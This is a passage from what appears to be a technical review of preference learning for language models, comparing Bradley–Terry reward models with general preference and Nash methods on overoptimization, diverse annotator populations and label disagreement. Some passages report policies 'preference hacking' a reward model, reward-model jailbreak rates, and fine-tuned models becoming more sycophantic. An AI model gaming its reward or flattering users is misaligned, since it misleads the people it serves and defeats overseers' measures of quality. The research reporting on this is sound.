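But that 59.8% is the best of twelve results. Five of the twelve policies beat the reward-trained one, and only two did so by more than the margin of error. The win rate over the reward-trained policy also falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1% as the starting model's weight in Nash-MD's blended opponent increases from 0.125 to 0.25 to 0.375. A smooth effect of the blend wouldn't produce that dip, so differences between individual runs probably account for several percentage points.

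The KL penalties also differed, with a weight of 0.05 for the reward-trained policy and 0.008 for the Nash policies, chosen in separate searches. When score gaps are small, a ratio of about four would put equal pressure on both kinds of policy. The actual ratio was just over six, so the penalty on the Nash policies was relatively weaker. Munos and colleagues write that a fair comparison is difficult and that they aren't trying to show that either method is superior.

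A newer paper, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025), trains Gemma 3 4B with three algorithms, using preferences from the same 2B pairwise model for each. Online DPO repeatedly applies the Bradley–Terry-based DPO loss to new samples from the policy. Online IPO is a simple form of self-play for general preferences. Nash Prox, the new method, is Online IPO with a second penalty that steadies training by keeping the policy close to a slow-moving average of its own recent weights.

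A 27B judge model preferred Nash Prox to Online DPO 53.4% of the time and to Online IPO 56.3% of the time. But it also preferred Online DPO to Online IPO 52.8% of the time. If dropping Bradley–Terry were enough to improve results, Online IPO should have beaten Online DPO. Since the extra penalty is the main difference between Nash Prox and Online IPO, steadier training seems to matter more here than the change of objective. These margins are all small compared with those over the starting model, which each method beat in 93–94% of comparisons.

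The objective mattered more in an artificial problem that Tiapkin and colleagues built so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit the preferences. There, Online DPO moved away from the equilibrium during training, and Nash Prox came closest to it. Nash Prox can therefore gain an advantage when violations of the Bradley–Terry assumption are large. Its three-point lead on real prompts could mean that the violations in the 2B model's preferences were mild, or that the judge's preferences didn't have the same violations.

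### How pressure magnifies a wrong ranking

In the A/B/C population, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons scores B about 0.22 above A and A about 1.13 above C, although most people prefer A to B. Suppose the starting policy gives the three responses equally often. The formula for the optimal policy, π₀·exp(r/β), then gives:

| β | A | B | C | Win rate against the starting policy | Win rate against always answering A |
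|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 39% | 49% | 13% | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 59% | 4% | 58.6% | 43.7% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 61.6% | 40.1% |

Mild optimization mostly removes C, which makes both A and B more likely. Strong optimization then amplifies a score gap of 0.22 until the policy almost always answers B. The policy's win rate against one that always answers A rises a little at first, then falls below its starting value. The developer may never notice this drop, because the win rate against the starting policy keeps improving.

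Strong optimization is harmless when the model gives the right response the highest score. In the 70–70–75 example, the fitted odds are wrong for every pair, but A, the right response, still scores highest. At β = 0.1 the policy answers A more than 99% of the time. So the damage from strong optimization depends on how often misspecification gives a wrong response the highest score, and average accuracy over all pairs is a poor measure of that.

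The mix of comparisons also changes as the policy is trained. B leads in the fitted scores only while C makes up more than two ninths (about 22%) of the samples, and training at β = 1 reduces C's share to 13%. If the developer collected new comparisons from this policy and refitted the reward model, A would come first and the next round of training would correct the mistake.

After training at β = 0.05, fresh data would help much less. A now makes up about 1% of samples, so only 2.3% of random pairs compare A with B, and nearly all the others compare B with itself. At β = 1, 38% of pairs compare A with B. Strong optimization against a frozen reward model therefore amplifies the error and also reduces the variety of samples needed to detect it.

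Munos and colleagues see an advantage here for general preference models, which depend much less on the mix of collected pairs than reward models do. Developers can therefore keep a preference model and add new comparisons as the policy changes, whereas they have to relearn a reward model. SPPO can also shift toward A as C disappears, but it never does so with a frozen Bradley–Terry model that favors B.

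### Near-certain preferences

Optimization can also go wrong with only two responses. If everyone prefers response y to response z, the correct preference probability is 1, which Bradley–Terry can't reach with any finite score gap, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of y against z by exp(gap/β). As the gap grows without limit, z's probability therefore falls to zero, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy, whatever the value of β.

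Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO. The argument also applies to nearly unanimous preferences. A 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 99.99% preference to a gap of 9.2. Telling these apart would take thousands of labels on one pair, but the second gap has twice the effect on the policy's log-odds. When each pair has only one label, every preference in the data looks unanimous. In practice, sharing weights between prompts and stopping training early keep the gaps finite, but no one deliberately chooses the resulting limit.

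IPO replaces the log-odds of the human preference with a bounded quantity. If people prefer y to z with probability p, the target change in the policy's log-odds of y over z is (p − ½)/β. With β = 0.1, the largest target change is 5, at p = 1, which multiplies the odds of y over z by about 148. A smaller β allows a larger change, but the limit is always finite.

A developer can get a similar limit while keeping Bradley–Terry. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that takes a few example comparisons along with the prompt and gives each response a score and a confidence value. The scores predict preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores and confidence values together define a distribution over the true preference probability, and training penalizes this distribution's distance from a uniform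 one.

Hong and colleagues prove that with this penalty, the loss is lowest at a finite score gap. If the penalty has weight w, the predicted probability that minimizes the loss for a pair whose label favors y is (1 + w)/(1 + 2w), which is 67% for w = 1 and 92% for w = 0.1. The weight shrinks as the number of examples grows, so with sixteen examples and a base weight of 0.1, this probability rises to 99.4%.

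Their conclusion that the penalty prevents overoptimization is too strong. Their theorem shows that the reward gap within a pair can't grow without limit, but a reward model can rank responses wrongly even when the gaps are modest. In the A/B/C example, shrinking every gap by the same factor would still leave B ranked first, and lowering β would undo the shrinkage.

Near-certain preferences are a real problem, but limiting a Bradley–Terry model's scores would deal with it. The limits built into HRC and the GPM may therefore explain part of any lead their policies have.

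### Overoptimization when a single score is correct

Under strong optimization, the reward model's score often keeps rising, while the quality it is supposed to measure rises at first and then falls. This overoptimization also occurs when one score per response can represent preferences exactly, so its occurrence alone does not show that Bradley–Terry is at fault.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold score, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on the larger model's choices, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score as KL divergence from the starting policy increased. The gold score rose and then fell, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the smaller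 model scores highest. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores.

In each pair, the response with the higher gold score was always labeled the winner, so there were no cycles and no disagreements between annotators. These labels aren't strictly Bradley–Terry choices based on the gold scores, which would sometimes favor the lower-scoring response. Because every preference is certain, the argument about unlimited gaps could apply to the reinforcement learning runs. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and the gold scores order every pair as labeled. The overoptimization in best-of-n must therefore come from the smaller models' errors in learning that order, due to limited data or capacity.

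General preference models have these errors too. Munos and colleagues evaluated their policies with both the preference model used for training and PaLM 2, an independent judge. Much of the Nash policies' gain under the training model didn't carry over to PaLM 2. The self-play policy beat the reward-trained policy 74% of the time under the training model and 49% under PaLM 2. For the best Nash-MD policy, the figures were 77% and 60%. The training model's figures include a KL adjustment, but at a weight of 0.008, the policies' KL divergences would have to differ by about 30 to explain the self-play gap.

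One policy in the same experiment was trained only to beat the fixed starting model. It won 15% of comparisons against the reward-trained policy, and Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have been "preference hacking", or exploiting quirks of the preference model. Quality can drop under strong optimization with either a reward model or a preference model, so such a drop is not a sign of misspecification.

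### Comparing policies at the same KL

If misspecification matters most under strong optimization, experiments need to measure how much each policy has been optimized. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. compare policies after equal numbers of rounds and don't report the policies' KL divergences. The same number of rounds can produce quite different amounts of optimization. Under SPPO, a preference model that gives a response a 90% win rate produces a target change four times as large as one that gives it 60%, even though both models favor the same response.

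The differences in answer length are some evidence that the policies moved different distances from their starting points. The KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a policy that has learned to write much longer answers has probably moved further. The GPM policies may have done worse on length-controlled win rates because of the preference model or because training moved them further, and the published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

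A better experiment would train several policies with each preference model, at a range of KL penalties, and plot an independent judge's verdict against KL. If Bradley–Terry's error grows with optimization pressure, the two curves should start close together and then separate. Showing that misspecification is responsible would also require a control in which one score per response correctly describes the preferences. For example, a single gold reward model could supply the labels in one version and a mixture of several in another. A gap would point to the Bradley–Terry assumption only if it appeared with the mixture and vanished with the single model.

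Best-of-n sampling would allow a similar comparison with less compute, because it needs no policy training. Picking one response out of n can't produce a KL divergence above log n − (n − 1)/n, whichever model is used to pick it. The limit is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.2 for n = 500. A developer could draw one set of samples, select one response with a Bradley–Terry model and one with a GPM, and ask people to compare the two. Differences in step size or training stability couldn't affect the result. The test wouldn't optimize as strongly as a long reinforcement learning run, but it would show whether the gap grows with n.

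### What the Nash objective costs

Training toward a Nash equilibrium becomes harder as the KL penalty weakens. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that a simple self-play method converges if the penalty is strong enough. Their proof doesn't apply below that threshold, and they leave open whether the method still converges there. In their artificial problem, the competing methods' distance from the equilibrium rose and fell during training.

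In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out that a strong penalty speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium away from the one that the preferences alone would give. They propose solving the penalized problem, using the solution as the new reference policy, and repeating. In theory this sequence reaches the unpenalized equilibrium. But each new reference lets the policy move further from the starting model, so it can end up producing responses unlike any in the preference data.

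That is a serious risk for a general preference model, because it can infer less than Bradley–Terry from the same comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, and never compare A with C. Bradley–Terry predicts that they would prefer A to C 84.5% of the time, and ranks A first. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, that figure could be anything. If most people prefer A to C, the Nash policy always answers A. If 70% prefer C to A, it gives each response a third of the time. If 90% prefer C to A, a policy that always answers A loses 90% of its comparisons with one that always answers C. Collecting more labels on the first two pairs can't determine which case is true.

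Cui and Du (2022), in *When Are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, worked out the general condition for learning an equilibrium from a fixed dataset. The data has to show how each equilibrium policy does against any policy the opponent might switch to, not just against the other equilibrium policy.

Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024) bring this result to language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. They prove that, under Bradley–Terry, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data covers well. They also prove that no algorithm can give the same kind of guarantee for general preferences.

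With 500 possible responses to a prompt, any 499 comparisons that link them all are enough to place every response on one Bradley–Terry scale, given enough labels on each comparison. Confirming that one response beats all the others also takes 499 comparisons, but each must include that response, and the developer doesn't know in advance which one it is. A neural network can reduce the number of comparisons needed by generalizing from similar text, but this requires another assumption, about which comparisons resemble each other.

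Collecting new comparisons during training would supply some of the missing coverage. It would also help the simpler model, since one round of new data from a moderately optimized policy corrects the Bradley–Terry fit in the A/B/C example. General preference models therefore have the clearest theoretical advantage when a developer optimizes hard without collecting new labels, but gaps in the old data can also hurt them most in that case.

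## Populations whose members want different things

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help when labelers want different things. Their pooled choices can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption even if each person's choices satisfy it. Pooling also removes information about how strongly each person feels, which a general preference model trained on the same labels can't recover. Recording who gave each label should help more, although the gains with real people have so far been small.

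### How a strong minority loses

Suppose 70% of people prefer response B to response A by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer A to B by 6. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own scores. Averaged over everyone, A is better by

0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 units.

But the share of comparisons that A wins is only

0.7 × σ(−1) + 0.3 × σ(6) ≈ 48.8%.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices therefore scores B about 0.05 higher than A. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy for these scores at β = 0.1 produces B 1.65 times as often as A. If the reward were the average utility instead, the optimal policy would produce A about 60,000 times as often as B.

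A stronger preference among the minority would barely change the comparison results, because its members already choose A almost every time. If they preferred A by 600 units instead of 6, A would still win only 48.8% of comparisons.

As with any single pair of responses, Bradley–Terry isn't misspecified here. A general preference model learns the same 48.8%, and without a KL penalty the Nash policy always answers B. A different population, in which everyone prefers B by 0.05, would produce the same data, and there B really is better on average. No method can tell from these labels which population it is dealing with. (With a realistic amount of data, the fit could favor either response. It would take about 6,400 labels to distinguish 48.8% from an even split by two standard errors.)

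A is not obviously the right answer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that the learning target should be average utility because widely accepted axioms support it. But under Bradley–Terry, a unit of utility measures how consistently someone chooses. An annotator who cares only a little but answers carefully looks the same as one who cares a lot, so the average can give careful people extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

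### A cycle from two consistent groups

Now add a compromise, C, which everyone values exactly halfway between A and B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30% of people | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.25 |

Although each of the two groups follows Bradley–Terry exactly, their pooled choices form a cycle in which A beats C 55% of the time, C beats B 55% of the time, and B beats A 51% of the time.

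The misspecification does no harm in this case. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses A, C, B, the same order as their average utilities. A general preference model represents the cycle correctly, and its Nash policy gives A and B about 44% of the time each and C 11%. That policy's average utility is 1.25, compared with 1.8 for always answering A. The Bradley–Terry model does better only by luck, since removing C from the data would put B first again. Still, a more accurate model of the pooled choices can lead to a policy that people value less.

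### Labels that mix two objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. To study the effect of instructions, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators judged about half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the rest by which was more harmless.

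They trained one standard reward model on each half and a third on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one, and the "jailbreak rate" is the share of prompts on which a model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

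Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the predicted preference is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A response that does well under one objective and badly under the other should get a large s. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The developer can then rank responses by their average score or, more cautiously, by the bottom 1% of their range.

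| Model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| DPL, normal curve, average score | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| DPL, normal curve, bottom 1% | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| DPL, list of scores, average score | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| DPL, list of scores, bottom 1% | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

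The model trained on the mixed labels was a compromise that still scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. DPL detected the mixture. When it used a normal curve for each response's range of scores, differences between responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate halves, but 53% for the combined data. The rest came from the spread within each response's range.

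Detecting the conflict didn't reduce the jailbreak rate by itself, though. With responses ranked by average score, both DPL models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. The improvement came from ranking by the bottom 1% of scores instead, which changes the objective. That objective makes sense for safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject a response, but it would also reject a response that most people love and a few dislike.

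Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer could instead train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them explicitly. This requires knowing which objective each annotator used. HH-RLHF records this, but annotators may also interpret the same instructions differently, which no dataset records automatically.

### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

If comparisons don't determine average utility, a developer might try a different goal, such as maximizing the utility of the worst-off group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this goal isn't well defined. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it can change which group is worst off. Suppose one group prefers X to Y by 1 and another prefers Y to X by 1. If the first group's scores are all 10 higher,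 the second group is worse off under either option, so the developer should choose Y. If the second group's scores are 10 higher instead, the developer should choose X.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem. The simple average over people is the natural choice because it weights everyone equally. But they prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. This extends a similar result by Siththaranjan and colleagues to Bradley–Terry and other continuous choice models.

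The groups are also hard to recover from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as if everyone were choosing at random. Asking each person to rank all three would reveal the difference, because nobody in the divided population puts B first, whereas a third of random rankings do. Raheja and Pochhi state the general result that pairwise preferences alone can't identify the distribution of annotator types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend collecting richer feedback for this reason. Some methods alternate between estimating each annotator's type and training a policy for each type, but they need extra assumptions to guarantee that they find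 the right types.

Asking the same person twice gives a developer part of the missing information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that developers can measure lasting disagreement by comparing how often one annotator contradicts themselves with how often two annotators disagree. In the 70/30 population, two randomly chosen people disagree about A and B 50% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers only 28% of the time. If everyone were equally unsure, the two figures would match. The calculation assumes that people answer afresh the second time instead of remembering what they said.

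Repeat labels still don't determine which response is better on average. Suppose half the population prefers A by 1.53 units and the other half prefers B by 1.71. As in the 70/30 population, A wins 48.8% of comparisons and people contradict themselves 28% of the time. But B's average utility is now 0.09 higher than A's, whereas in the 70/30 population A's is 1.1 higher than B's.

Shirali and colleagues therefore use pairs of labels from the same person only for an approximate correction to DPO. They estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person and use that estimate to adjust the predicted choice probabilities. In a small simulation with three equally common types of people, ordinary DPO favored responses in the middle, while the corrected version favored the two regions with the highest average reward.

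If someone from every group labels every pair, the average utility gap can be recovered exactly. A representative panel of ten people from the 70/30 population has seven who lean toward B and three who strongly prefer A. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of the ten individual odds, or e^(−7 + 18) = e^11. The exponent is ten times the average utility gap of 1.1, so training on unanimous votes alone recovers the average exactly. But this panel would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the optimum must discard every pair on which the panel disagrees. It is more practical to train a reward model for each group, average their scores and use the result to relabel the data.

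A test of the unanimity method used Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF prompts and simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The Bradley–Terry formula did not change, so the gains came from the labels. The simulation repeated each vote until the three annotators agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

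### How much average utility a method can lose

These results suggest that mixed populations are mainly a problem of data and objectives, which a more flexible preference model can't fix by itself. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give the main counterargument in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They prove that Nash learning loses less average utility than RLHF in the worst case, even when both use the same anonymous comparisons.

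In their model, each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with probability σ(b·(difference in utility)). A larger b means more reliable choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons. The reported figure is for the worst possible population, and a distortion of 1 means no loss. For large b, the bounds are roughly:

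| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | b/2 | b/2 |
| Nash learning | b/2 | b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between b and b²/4 | grows at least exponentially with b |

Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens out. A small difference in utility changes the choice probability by b/4 per unit, but a full difference of 1 changes it by only σ(b) − ½. If people choose their favorite response over their least favorite 99% of the time, then b is about 4.6 and these figures are 1.15 and 0.49. Weak preferences can therefore count up to 2.34 times as much, per unit of utility, as strong ones.

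One can construct a population in which pairwise comparisons don't reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose about 19% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. People split almost evenly on every pair, even though the special response has an average utility of about 0.19 and every other response has about 0.08.

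The Nash policy never does worse than this factor of 2.34. It at least ties with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so overcounting weak preferences can hurt it only in that comparison. RLHF instead scores each response by how it does against the responses in the dataset, so the factor enters the proof twice and the bound is about 5.5 when there is no KL limit.

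RLHF's guarantee gets much worse with a KL limit, because the policy may have to choose among responses that the reward model represents badly. In a numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' construction, with b = 4.6, 96% of people value response Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. Of the responses annotators see, 98% are Z. Y beats Z slightly more often than X does (4.9% against 4.4%), so the fitted reward puts Y above X, even though 69% of people would choose X over Y in a direct comparison.

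This wouldn't matter if the policy could answer Z. But if the starting model almost never produces Z, a KL limit can rule out Z while leaving the policy free to move between X and Y. RLHF then moves the policy toward Y, which has an average utility of 0.04, instead of X, which has 0.19. Nash learning compares X with Y directly and chooses X. In this case misspecification causes the damage, and using a general preference model with the Nash objective fixes it.

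The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the policy can produce. Comparison data usually come from the starting model, and the exponential bound doesn't cover that case. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be there. If a developer chooses the two responses in each pair in certain correlated ways, RLHF's distortion has no limit, whatever the value of b.

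A worst-case bound also doesn't determine which method does better on a particular population. When the options were A, B and the compromise C, the Bradley–Terry fit led to an average utility of 1.8 and Nash learning led to 1.25, well within its guarantee.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how often the Borda order depends on which answers are compared most often. They first estimated how much different groups valued each answer. Changing how often each answer was compared could alter the order for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. In half of the cases where the order could change, shifting less than 23% of the probability between answers was enough. Even for the other 80% of questions, the Borda order could differ from the order by average utility.

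### What annotator information has gained so far

A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can often avoid measuring how strongly users prefer one response to another. In the 70/30 population, always answering B gives an average utility of 0.7 and always answering A gives 1.8. Answering each group with the response it prefers raises the average to 2.5, and the developer only needs to know which response that is.

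*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm called GLHF. It learns one policy that can respond differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. With enough data, the policy matches the best possible distortion bound within every group at once. If the members of a group share a favorite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. The guarantee assumes that each individual's choices follow Bradley–Terry, because that connects choices to utility. Bradley–Terry causes problems only when a developer applies it to the whole population.

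They tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. The ratings were real, but the comparisons were simulated from them, with one per person. The table gives the distortion of each method in its worst group, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Same value for every coffee (no training) | 1.12 |
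| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have been better off with no training. The two versions of GLHF differ only in the group information, so that accounts for the gap between them. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the data, which may have made the benefit larger than it would be for arbitrary groups. They didn't test a Bradley–Terry reward model.

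 The untrained policy in the table picks each of the four coffees equally often.

Personalized reward models adapt to individual users, but much of the evidence for them comes from artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three widely used benchmarks. Two construct users who care about different qualities of a response, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions. Real people may not differ in the clear, learnable ways that these artificial users do.

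*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from real people's choices. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM, a study in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses. The benchmark includes only prompts on which personal taste seemed likely to matter and pairs of responses on which five AI judges disagreed. Three existing kinds of personalized reward model predicted between 54% and 61% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The typical Chatbot Arena user had supplied only seven comparisons, which is very little data for learning someone's taste.

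Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with real people in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and another was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were versions of the 8B model fine-tuned on the PRISM ratings, one with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled preferences and the other with a variant of DPO that also learned a short numerical profile of each participant.

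Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalized one did only marginally better than the pooled one. So ordinary DPO, which applies a single Bradley–Terry model to a very diverse population, provided most of the benefit. This is evidence that pooling does less harm in practice than the worst-case results allow.

The experiment is weaker evidence about prompts that many people share, because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and each prompt has ratings only from the person who wrote it. A pooled model has to compromise only where people with different tastes write similar prompts, and Kirk and colleagues point out that the model can learn some individual preferences from the prompts. Tastes may also have changed in two years, and a handful of conversations per person may be too few to learn a useful profile. Both fine-tuned models used the Bradley–Terry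 formula, so the experiment doesn't show whether a general preference model would have done better with either kind of data.

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits may be harmful over time. A reward model that predicted every participant's choices perfectly would reward these traits too.

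## Prompts on which people disagree

When several annotators compare the same two responses, they often disagree about which is better. Bradley–Terry reward models tend to score disputed pairs as confidently as pairs everyone agrees on, and a policy trained hard against such scores gives the majority's answer nearly every time. The formula can represent a split vote, so most of the problem seems to come from the labels and the training objective.

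### How often people disagree, and about what

Most public datasets release one combined label per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who chose the better response and marked it as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

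The team read samples of disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
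| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Michael Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. The categories make that plausible but don't prove it, because no annotator judged the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 judgments after three days. They preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. Someone who picked their favorite with 80% probability each time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time.

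That much inconsistency could explain a lot of apparent disagreement. MultiPref's four annotators are two crowd workers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a label. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups preferred opposite responses 9.2% of the time. Chance alone would produce about the same rate of reversals (leaving out ties) if all four people independently picked the same favored response 82% of the time, so these reversals don't by themselves show a lasting difference between experts and the crowd. Nobody knows what share of these disputes comes from contested prompts, on which people disagree in a stable way. Measuring that share would require repeat labels from the same people on the same pairs.

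Some split labels may not reflect disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what a combined label measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable, and *Beyond the Binary* adds the case where the two responses are paraphrases.

Little of this evidence concerns political or moral questions. The closest figures are for disagreements over safety and refusals in MultiPref. In one of these, the prompt was a question about why Latinos are privileged, and the two responses rejected the premise in different ways. Jha points out that PRISM can't be used to calculate a disagreement rate because no two participants rated the same responses.

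### What reward models do with a divided vote

Under Bradley–Terry, if 60% of people prefer A to B, the score gap between them is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 95% prefer A, the gap is about 2.94. A good reward model would therefore assign small gaps to pairs on which people disagree and large gaps to pairs on which they agree.

Michael Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the models gave the response they scored higher an average win probability of 79% with majority labels and 67% with all labels. The averages were about the same on disputed pairs. Even on pairs that most annotators called a tie, they were 66% and 58%. Skywork's 27B reward model averaged 84% on pairs with no opposition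 and 76% on ties.

With all the labels, the model's confidence is about right on average, since it matched 64.8% of individual annotators' choices. But its confidence is spread too evenly, so it is too high on disputed pairs and probably too low on agreed ones. Majority labels raised its confidence much more than its accuracy, which was 66.3%. Dividing every score by a constant would lower the average confidence but wouldn't help the model distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

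### Labels, overfitting or the formula?

Majority voting exaggerates the majority's lead. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of five favors A 68% of the time. The reward gap that best fits the majority labels is therefore 0.77 instead of 0.41, and more data won't correct the error. Training on all five labels removes this bias, because the average loss then equals the loss from training on the vote share. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the general case for training on all the labels when annotators systematically disagree.

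A single randomly chosen label per pair is also unbiased, but this helps only if the network pools similar pairs. A network that memorizes each label will keep widening the reward gap between the two responses, as it would for any near-certain preference.

The Bradley–Terry formula itself can cause overconfidence when the data links three or more responses. In the earlier A/B/C population, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the polarizing response A a 76% chance of beating C, but the true figure is 60%. The normal-curve version of distributional preference learning (DPL) fits a separate average and spread for each response. It can come within one percentage point of the true figure for every pair if A's spread is 50 times as large as the others'.

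Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, ran experiments that help separate these explanations. They trained Bradley–Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels, and also trained a model with an average and a spread for each response. They then tested the predicted probabilities on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using the Brier score, which is the average squared error. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. These results are for a 3B Llama base model:

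| Training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.242 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.267 | 0.285 | 0.264 |

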